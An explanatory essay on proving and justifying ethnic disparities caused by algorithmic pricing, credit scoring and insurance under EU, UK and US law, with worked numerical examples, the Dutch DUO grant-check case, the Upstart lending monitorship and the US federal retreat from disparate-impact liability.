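Researchers can collect prices with test purchases or volunteers, but they often have to estimate ethnicity, as the regulator in Washington, D.C. did from names and addresses. The method combines the probability based on a person's surname with the probability based on where they live. For example, a minority might make up 10% of the population, but 40% of the people with a certain surname and 30% of the residents of a certain neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, that a person belongs to the minority. The odds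 in the neighbourhood (30 to 70) are 3.9 times the national odds (10 to 90). Multiplying 0.67 by 3.9 gives odds of about 2.6, so somebody with this surname in this neighbourhood has a 72% chance of belonging to the minority. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

Random mistakes in labelling people make a gap look smaller. Suppose 70% of the people an auditor labels as minority belong to the minority, as do 3% of the people labelled as others. The auditor will then measure only 67% of the true gap.

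But the mistakes are often not random, because the address is used both to guess ethnicity and to set the price. An auditor who labelled everyone in area A as Roma and everyone in area B as not Roma would find a gap of €2, 50% more than the true €1.33. If the auditor instead used probabilities, counting each visitor from area A as 70% Roma and each visitor from area B as 3.3% Roma, the result would be exactly €1.33. Like other data about areas, though, the weighted figures would miss a price gap between neighbours.

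Huang and Hooker cite work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou showing that when ethnicity is estimated, the data may not determine the disparity, because several different values can fit equally well. Correct standard errors don't solve this, because they describe sampling uncertainty, not the error from putting people in the wrong group.

### The burden of proof

The law makes the claimant's task easier partly by shifting the burden of proof, as article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive requires. In Britain, under section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the claimant must first present facts from which a court could conclude, "in the absence of any other explanation", that the defendant broke the law. The court must then find against the defendant unless the defendant proves otherwise.

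This helps people who have some evidence, such as a set of test purchases. It is little help to a customer who knows only that the shop quoted €12, because they can't tell from a single price how the shop's pricing affects Roma in general.

Claimants don't have to prove why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. This was the central issue in *Essop*, where forty-nine Home Office employees challenged a promotion test that minority and older candidates failed more often. Nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the employees had to prove the reason, and the Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

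The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. No version of the British or European definition had ever required an explanation, and the court held that a claimant need not show why a practice disadvantages a group: "It is enough that it does." Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, gave the example of chess. There is no generally accepted explanation for women's lower average grades, but a job that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage. The claimant must prove a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, and Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017) notes that this applies to the individual as well as the group. A Roma visitor from area B, who saw the lower price, would struggle to prove that link.

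The ruling is very useful for machine learning cases, because someone who can show that a credit model refuses Roma more often doesn't need to find out which combination of inputs is responsible. Even the model's developers might not know. But the employees in *Essop* had strong figures because their employer knew its candidates' ethnicity and had commissioned a report on the results, while customers of a web shop have no such report.

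### The right to an explanation

Data protection law lets individuals ask for information themselves. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy.

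An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different people get the same value. The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The EU court's ruling was less specific. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, CK can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret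 must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

Such an explanation is a start for a discrimination claim. CK might learn that her address lowered her score, which would identify the neutral criterion, but not whether people of her ethnic origin generally score lower. The expert's list of other people's scores would have been more useful for showing that, but she would still have needed information on those people's ethnicity. The right to an explanation also covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This ruling arose from a refused phone contract, but a price of €12 instead of €10 may well be too minor to qualify.

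### May a company collect ethnicity data to look for bias?

The GDPR gives European companies a good reason, or at least an excuse, for not knowing their customers' ethnicity. It places ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added an exception, but it covered only providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk AI systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examined this exception soon after the Act came into force.

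The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced that rule, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and systems that are not high-risk. A web shop or car insurer that uses AI to set prices can now rely on it.

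The conditions are strict. Using the data must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* also requires that:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the company limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation
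- only authorised people have access, under documented controls
- no other party receives or can access the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed the data.

These safeguards are understandable, since lists of people's ethnic origin can be misused. But the ban on sharing makes it hard for a company to give the data to an outside researcher, and deletion may remove evidence that a later claimant would need. Even under the article, customers can also decline to state their ethnicity, and those who state it may differ from those who don't.

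Article 4a permits testing for bias outside the high-risk category but expressly does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III this duty now applies only from 2 December 2027. The list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance or ordinary shop prices, so companies in those markets can choose not to find out how their prices affect ethnic minorities.

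Public equality bodies have somewhat better access than individual claimants. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, they can obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act if they need it for their work. They get it through the authorities that supervise the market. However, a shop that has never tested its prices may have no relevant documentation.

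## Objective justification: when a disparity is lawful

A customer who proves that a pricing rule puts Roma at a particular disadvantage has not yet won. The company can defend the rule by showing that it passes a test with four parts:

1. Aim: the rule serves an aim that the law accepts.
2. Suitability: the rule helps to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: the company could not achieve the aim with less harm to the group.
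4. Balance: the remaining harm is not out of proportion to the aim.

The company has to prove every part of its defence. The Racial Equality Directive mentions only a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary, but in the case about the electricity meters the CJEU told the Bulgarian court to also consider whether the disadvantages were disproportionate to the aim. The answers depend heavily on the facts, so the CJEU usually leaves them to national judges.

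### Is higher profit a legitimate aim?

The directive doesn't define "legitimate aim". Zuiderveen Borgesius discusses what might count as one, using the example of an online bookshop that sets prices by location to increase its profit. As a result, people in mainly Roma streets pay 20% more on average.

Making a profit is lawful, and article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. The CJEU relied on this freedom in *Achbita* (2017). A reception services company forbade its staff to wear visible political, philosophical or religious signs, and dismissed Samira Achbita for wearing an Islamic headscarf. The Court held that the ban was not direct discrimination but could be indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantaged people of a certain religion. However, it accepted that the company's wish to appear neutral to customers was in principle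 a legitimate aim. The Court has also held that the freedom to conduct a business includes freedom of contract, which normally lets sellers choose their prices.

Several legal scholars have criticised *Achbita* as too friendly to business. But if a neutral image is an acceptable aim, profit seems to be one too, since a company presumably wants the image for the sake of its profits.

However, the CJEU has never explicitly accepted profit as a legitimate aim. It has accepted more specific aims, such as preventing fraud and protecting health. In *Nikoloudi* (2005), it held that a member state cannot justify discrimination by budgetary considerations alone. By the same reasoning, perhaps a company cannot justify discrimination by profit alone. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions the possible reply that human rights law imposes stricter duties on states than on companies. In *Equality, artificial intelligence,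 algorithms and automated decisions* (2026), a set of slides for a legal training course, he predicts that a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim.

That prediction seems right, but the outcome depends largely on how the company words its aim. If the aim is the highest possible profit, no alternative can achieve it equally well, because the company chose its prices by maximising profit. The necessity test would then be pointless. Many different price lists would achieve the broader aim of running a profitable shop. A court that accepts profit as an aim should therefore be willing to consider alternatives that earn slightly less.

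### Suitability: the Dutch student-grant checks

A shop can usually show that price differentiation is a suitable way to increase profit. Research in economics and marketing finds that it tends to do so, and the shop can confirm this with its own sales figures. Suitability is harder to show when nobody has checked whether a criterion predicts what it is supposed to predict.

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays a grant to students who live away from home. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023 to help decide whom to check for misuse. Students in vocational education, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores, which made them more likely to be checked.

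None of the three criteria is ethnicity. But according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the system labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent, because students with such a background tend to live closer to their parents.

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and DUO could reasonably suspect that some students who claim to live two streets from their parents still live with them. However, PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO did not evaluate the algorithm and gave some students a higher risk score without proper justification. Duke Power had also used its diploma requirement and aptitude tests without properly justifying them.

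A list of the students whom inspectors caught could not have validated the criteria. Suppose 5% of both high-risk and low-risk students misuse the grant, so the profile is useless. If the agency checks 1,000 high-risk students and 100 low-risk ones, it will catch 50 high-risk students and 5 low-risk ones, which looks like strong support for the profile. The agency has to compare the rates of misuse in the two groups to see that the profile doesn't work, and it cannot do that if it checks nobody in the low-risk group.

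An investigation by the accountancy firm PwC found that people already knew in 2010 that DUO employees mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The Dutch education minister withdrew the risk profile, apologised, and had DUO select students at random instead.

In a survey reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), 32 lawyers said that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in court had a migrant background. That figure doesn't measure the effect of the score alone, because DUO's staff also chose whom to visit. In addition, 38 of the 70 lawyers approached provided no data. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory checking process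 is invalid. The government then announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to *DUO CUB*, an online archive on the case.

### Necessity and balance: the shop with two areas

The shop charges €12 in area A, where most of its Roma visitors live, and €10 in area B. Each unit costs the shop €4. The obvious alternative is to charge €10 everywhere.

| | €12 in A, €10 in B | €10 in both areas |
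|---|---|---|
| Buyers in area A | 400 | 500 |
| Profit in area A | 400 × €8 = €3,200 | 500 × €6 = €3,000 |
| Buyers in area B | 3,375 | 3,375 |
| Profit in area B | 3,375 × €6 = €20,250 | 3,375 × €6 = €20,250 |
| Total profit | €23,450 | €23,250 |

Ending the ethnic gap with a price of €10 would cost the shop €200, or 0.9% of its profit. Nobody would pay more than they do now, unlike with the single price of €10.16 considered earlier. The 400 people in area A who already buy the product would save €800 in total, and another 100 could afford it.

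The shop could also reduce the gap without ending it. If it charges a price *p* in area A, it loses

50 × (12 − *p*)²

euros compared with charging €12. At €11 the loss is only €50, or 0.2% of total profit, while the gap between Roma and others falls by half, from €1.33 to 67 cents. The first small step costs almost nothing because profit barely changes close to its highest point. The same is true of any smooth profit curve, so a company that has fully optimised its prices will usually have a less discriminatory alternative that costs it very little.

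The two prices are necessary in the strict sense that no other prices earn €23,450, but almost any optimised price would pass that test. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests looking at competitors, because a shop will struggle to show that it needs different prices if similar shops manage without them. He also points out that a shop may be unable to compare the effects of pricing schemes on Roma because it has no data on ethnicity. That is a fair excuse for not noticing the problem, but a shop doesn't need such data to charge everyone the same price.

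If a court accepts that the prices are necessary, it still has to weigh the interests on both sides. The shop has the freedom to conduct a business, but the CJEU allows public authorities to restrict that freedom in many ways in the public interest. Customers have an interest in low prices, and the Charter protects both consumers and the right to non-discrimination. The shop should probably lose, because it charges Roma 13% more on average to gain 0.9% in profit. However, a judge might consider €2 on an inexpensive product trivial, and Zuiderveen Borgesius stresses that judges have some freedom to decide either way.

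### When the verdict might change

According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, price differences are more problematic if they amount to hundreds of euros, affect necessities such as staple foods, or come from a seller with a monopoly. In his slides, he contrasts a supermarket with caviar, and a 25% price difference with a 1% difference.

If every amount in the example were 100 times larger, the shop would still lose 0.9% of its profit by charging a single price. But Roma would see prices €133 higher on average, which would be much harder to justify. The case against the shop would also be stronger if it sold baby food, since parents can't simply decide not to buy any, or if it were the only seller, since customers in area A could not avoid the higher price by going elsewhere.

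High fixed costs would help the shop's case. The €23,450 doesn't take account of rent, wages or other fixed costs. If these came to €23,000, a single price would reduce the shop's profit from €450 to €250, a fall of 44%. The shop could then argue that it needs area pricing to survive, so a court should probably ask for its full accounts before relying on the 0.9% figure.

A bigger difference in demand strengthens both the shop's case for charging different prices and Roma customers' case against it. Suppose the share of visitors in area A who buy were (40 − *p*)/40, so that the most profitable price there was €22. A uniform price of €10 would then cost the shop €3,600, or 13% of its profit, but the average price gap between Roma and others would also rise from €1.33 to €8.

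American regulators have sometimes expected companies to give up revenue. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to Honda's and Toyota's finance companies letting car dealers add a markup to customers' interest rates. In each case, the Bureau identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced interest income.

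### Insurance and credit: prices that follow cost

An insurer has a better argument than the shop because it can say it aims to charge each driver roughly what that driver will cost, which is a more specific aim than profit. In credit, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by an American law firm, says that predicting defaults with reasonable accuracy is likely to count as a legitimate interest, but that the limits of this interest are unsettled.

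Ignoring risk can also be much more expensive than ignoring willingness to pay. Suppose half of all drivers cost an insurer €200 a year and the other half cost €400. If one insurer charges everybody €300 while its competitors charge by risk, the low-risk drivers will leave. The insurer will then lose €100 a year on each high-risk driver until it raises its price to €400, at which point those drivers are no better off than if it had charged by risk.

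That argument is weaker against a rule that applies to the whole market. If every insurer had to charge €300 and the law required drivers to have insurance, low-risk drivers couldn't switch to a cheaper insurer or go without cover. But a court that hears a claim against one insurer can't impose a rule on the others, so it has to take seriously the risk that low-risk drivers would leave for competitors.

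A claimant can reply that a postcode describes a driver's neighbours as well as the driver, so the insurer should explain why it can't rely more on mileage or driving record. The claimant can add that drivers can't easily do without insurance and that the sums are large. The defence also covers only the part of the price that reflects cost, so an insurer would need another reason, such as higher fixed costs, for the few per cent that expected claims did not explain in Britain.

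However, dropping postcodes might not reduce the disparity much. In Washington, D.C., a large adjusted gap remained even though insurers there may not price by neighbourhood. An alternative that leaves the disparity unchanged does not make the original practice unnecessary.

A risk factor that the insurer has tested against actual claims will therefore usually be lawful, even if it disadvantages an ethnic group. The Dutch equality body took roughly this approach to Dazure's postcode premiums. An insurer that has only assumed a link between postcode and risk has a much weaker case, as DUO did.

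### Many models with the same accuracy

For any given task, there are usually many models that have almost the same accuracy but differ in how they treat individuals. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Companies that use machine learning often argue that reducing a disparity would make their predictions less accurate, but Black and colleagues think this argument rests on the false assumption that each task has one best model.

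Suppose 50 minority and 50 majority applicants ask for a loan, and 30 in each group would repay it. One model rejects 10 minority applicants who would repay and approves 10 majority applicants who would not, so it approves 40% of the minority and 80% of the majority. A second model makes the same number of mistakes of each kind but spreads them evenly across the groups, and approves 60% of both. Each model is right about 80 of the 100 applicants and approves 60 loans, 10 of which fail, so a lender that checks only accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

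If groups differ in how often they repay, there is a limit to what a lender can achieve. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate this limit. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with a weight λ for how much bad loans matter. As long as this score is no higher than

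*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

there is some way of choosing borrowers that is at least as useful and has no gap in approval rates. Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their repayment rates (*r*₁ being the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers overall.

For example, suppose 80% of 800 majority applicants and 60% of 200 minority applicants would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only those who would repay, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. It could close the gap with the fewest mistakes by approving 40 minority applicants who will default. It would then approve everyone who would repay and 40 of the 240 who would not, for a score of 1 − 40/240, or 0.83. With λ set at 1, the formula also gives 0.83. Laufer and colleagues think that few real models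 are good enough for this limit to matter.

However, the proof shows only that a better set of decisions exists. Finding it could require knowing in advance who will repay. Lending to people who will default may also harm them. Caro and Gillis (2024) warn that reducing differences in outcomes can make lending decisions less accurate for the most vulnerable borrowers.

### How to search for a less discriminatory model

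The simplest method is to train the same kind of model many times with small random changes and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. Developers can also try different inputs or settings, or change the target variable. Black and colleagues give the example of models that select American tax returns to audit. When researchers had the models predict how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, the disparity fell without any new data.

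Laufer and colleagues tested random retraining on two public data sets. They drew 100 models at a time, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people and then measured its disparity on another. On data about American incomes, the chosen decision tree's gap in selection rates was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's, with no significant loss of usefulness. For logistic regression the improvement was 1.7 points, with a small loss of usefulness. For random forests it was at most about one point, and usefulness rose slightly. On a smaller German credit data set, they found no significant improvement.

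A company can always train another model in search of a less discriminatory one, so it needs to know when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuing while the expected benefit of one more model exceeds the cost of training it. If a lender values each percentage-point reduction in disparity at $1,000 and a model costs $10 to train, it can stop when the next model is expected to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 points. The lender can't know this expected reduction exactly, but the paper's method calculates an upper limit from the models trained so far. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

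In their experiments, the difference between the models with the largest and smallest disparities was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another was only hundredths of a per cent. They trained about 4 million models in total and estimated that renting the computers would have cost about $165.

The 20% compares the two extremes among thousands of models, so it doesn't show how much a typical company would gain. The smaller improvements that Laufer's team measured on new data are a better guide to that. Hays and colleagues trained their models on small samples, while lenders may have records on millions of people. They expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

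### Hindsight and overfitting

A claimant who searches for an alternative rule after the event has an unfair advantage. With enough flexibility, Laufer and colleagues point out, the claimant can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the company's old data and has no disparity among its actual applicants. Such a rule could just memorise who repaid, which would make it useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on new people.

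The same problem affects companies that search in good faith. In the random forest tests on the income data, the model that looked least discriminatory during development was also the least discriminatory on new people only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that considered 100 models will therefore often have rejected one that later looks less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to punish companies for this.

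They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. But under generous assumptions about what a company knows, the company can get as close to that model as it likes with reasonable effort. This supports a legal rule under which an alternative counts only if it reduces the disparity by more than a trivial amount.

### Upstart: how equal must the alternative be?

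The best evidence from a real lender comes from Upstart, an American company whose software assesses loan applicants for banks and investors. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about its use of applicants' education data, Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The monitor found that Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, and tried different combinations of inputs and settings to find alternatives.

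It compared two alternatives with the existing model. Accuracy here is a confidential error score on which lower is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models reduced the disparity, and Model 4 brought every group's approval rate to at least 90% of the comparison group's. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either model because more people would have taken out loans, but the expected losses would have fallen on its partners. These profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts borrowers' behaviour perfectly, and Relman Colfax says it does not.

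The monitor would have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. It estimated that the existing model's error score was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and argued that a model within that range served Upstart's purposes equally well. Upstart objected that the two models should be compared directly on the same loans. This is a reasonable statistical point, because two models' scores can both vary widely from one set of loans to another while one model is consistently more accurate on each set.

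A reliable difference may still be too small to matter. In a separate test, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the period used to develop both models, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This result needs some caution because information from the later period had influenced the choice of inputs.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this standard, and the two sides never agreed on it. The report warns that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, companies may rarely or never adopt one. It also says that some loss of measured accuracy is common in practice. Black and colleagues are more optimistic and expect that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists.

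American law doesn't settle how much worse an alternative may be. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while some agencies have accepted one that is comparably effective. Courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, but one early appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice.

### Who has to search?

In the United States, the claimant normally has to prove that an alternative exists, even after the company has shown a business necessity. Black and colleagues want companies to show that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before they used a model, because companies have the data and already compare many models during development. The monitor needed most of two years to examine Upstart's model with the company's cooperation, and Upstart had replaced the model by the time it finished. A claimant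 facing an uncooperative lender would have much less chance of finding an alternative.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a cheaper method for claimants. A claimant trains as few as seven small models and uses a formula to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a large model could achieve. If the company's model falls well short of these, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists. So far they have tested the formula only on synthetic data. The claimant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the sizes of the company's model and its training set.

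European claimants have an advantage here, because the company must prove necessity as part of its defence. An insurer that has compared several models and recorded their effects on ethnic groups can show a court why it rejected the alternatives. An insurer that looked only at accuracy will find it harder to prove that it needed the model it chose.

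## Which laws look at effects and which require intent

A company has to justify an ethnic disparity only where the law covers effects as well as intent. European law generally does, including for jobs, loans and shop prices. In the United States it depends on the field, and since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to end liability for effects (disparate-impact liability) wherever it can.

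| Field | Can unequal effects alone break US federal law? |
|---|---|
| Government decisions challenged under the Constitution | No (*Washington v. Davis*, 1976) |
| Employment | Yes, under a 1991 statute |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes, within limits (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| Other credit | Disputed; the regulations allowed such claims until July 2026 |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Only under agency regulations, some of which the government has repealed |
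| Shop prices and car insurance | No |

The last row covers most of the prices researchers have studied. An American statute from 1866 gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including with shops and insurers, but the Supreme Court has held that only intentional discrimination violates it. If the shop with two areas were American, its Roma customers would have no federal claim unless somebody had raised the price in area A because Roma live there. The Asian families who saw higher prices at the Princeton Review would also have needed to show intent.

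The European rule is also harder to withdraw than several American effects rules, which were regulations that a single agency could rewrite. The governments of all the member states would have to agree to amend the Racial Equality Directive, and the European Parliament would have to consent. Britain has left the EU, so its Parliament could change the *Equality Act 2010* with an ordinary statute.

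### Intent under the Constitution

In the early 1970s, the police in Washington, D.C. required recruits to pass a written test of verbal ability. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Title VII did not yet cover the city's government when the case began, so two rejected applicants relied on the Constitution. An appeals court applied the effects test from *Griggs* and ruled in their favor.

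In *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had applied an effects test under the Constitution, and required proof of a discriminatory purpose. The judges worried that a constitutional effects test would cast doubt on taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements, which often weigh more heavily on poor people, and so on Black people on average. But the court left legislatures free to adopt such a test by statute. A year later, in *Arlington Heights*, it accepted that unequal effects can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

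### Effects in employment and housing law

In 1989 the Supreme Court made employment discrimination claims based on effects harder to win by requiring the claimant to disprove the employer's business justification. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The claimant must now show that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

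Having to identify a "particular" practice could be a problem for someone rejected by a machine-learning model, who can't tell which of hundreds of inputs was responsible. Under the 1991 statute, however, the claimant may challenge the whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

The Fair Housing Act has no comparable provision, and the Supreme Court decided only in 2015 that the Act covers effects. Texas distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas charity, complained that the state approved too many in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The court held by five votes to four that the charity could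 bring an effects claim, partly because Congress had amended the Act in 1988 knowing that appeals courts already allowed such claims.

The court also set a "robust causality requirement", under which the claimant must show a statistical disparity and identify the policy that produced it. The court feared that defendants might otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. The charity could not meet this requirement, and a district court dismissed its case in 2016.

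Appeals courts have since disagreed about what causation means. In 2018 one allowed a claim by Latino families against a Virginia trailer park that demanded proof of legal residence from every adult. The court found it enough that the rule affected Latinos far more often than others. In 2019 another court rejected a claim against Dallas landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers. Most voucher holders there were Black, but the court rejected the claim because the landlords had not caused that racial imbalance.

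A landlord who set rents by area, as the shop set its prices, would probably be open to a claim under the first approach but not under the second, because the landlord did not decide where Roma live. The first approach fits *Griggs* better, since Duke Power lost that case even though it had not run the segregated schools that left Black workers without diplomas. If defendants were liable only for disparities they had caused entirely themselves, hardly any claim about a proxy could succeed.

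### The federal retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute by executive order but can largely decide which cases the government brings. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give such cases low priority and reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. *Trump's Executive Order*, a reply by the civil rights coalition the Leadership Conference, objects that this pushes agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions the government has already won.

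The first major regulation to be cut back was the one implementing Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the regulation's ban on criteria that "have the effect of" discriminating, along with several related provisions. The department did not consult the public, relying on an exception for rules about grants and loans.

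This probably changed less in practice than it might seem. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court had held that private people could not sue under these regulations, so only the government could enforce them. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic", and it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of any kind from 2020 to 2024. Still, a police force that uses the department's grants to buy crime-prediction software no longer has to answer to the department for unintended racial effects. The Education Department dropped its effects standard for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

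The change to credit rules matters more for prices. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test" for lenders. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the test and added a statement that it does not apply under the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Mortgage borrowers can still use the Fair Housing Act, but people who take out car loans, credit cards or most personal loans can't.

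Two groups of claimants have challenged the credit rule:

- In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., together with another advocacy group and two companies that help lenders find bias in their models. The complaint is NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The claimants did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Under the court's timetable, the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports, so a ruling before then is unlikely.
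- On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They also object that the rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for the financial industry, predicts that the loser of the first case will appeal and that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court. Even if the claimants win, lenders may escape liability for what they did in the meantime, because the Act protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith before a court overturned it.

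In January 2026 the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed to delete its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that this would remove the department's test for who has to prove what. The proposal would not overrule *Inclusive Communities*.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule. By October 2026 the White House was reviewing the plan, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree reports that the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

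### The argument from the statutes' wording

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race. *The End of Disparate-Impact Liability?* (2025) argues that discrimination always involves a reason for acting, so nobody can discriminate unintentionally. It adds that the Senate did not pass Title VII until it was satisfied that the law covered only intentional discrimination. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, criticises *Griggs* for citing just one provision of Title VII, in a footnote and without explanation.

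That provision does give *Griggs* some support. It forbids an employer to classify employees in ways that deprive them of opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect" their status. This language is about results, although the provision too contains the words "because of". Whatever the Senate meant in 1964, Congress settled most of this question for employment in the 1991 statute, which mentions disparate impact by name.

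The argument is stronger for credit, because Congress never amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the same way. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well find that the Act creates no liability based on effects alone. But Regulation B stated for decades that the Act's legislative history indicated that Congress intended an effects test modelled on *Griggs*.

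### Pressure to balance results by race, and *Ricci*

A second objection is that liability for effects leads to the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust the results until the groups do equally well. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed the New Haven fire department's exam for promotion to lieutenant. The ratio of the pass rates, 0.54, was far below four-fifths, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for immediate promotion, so the city threw out the results.

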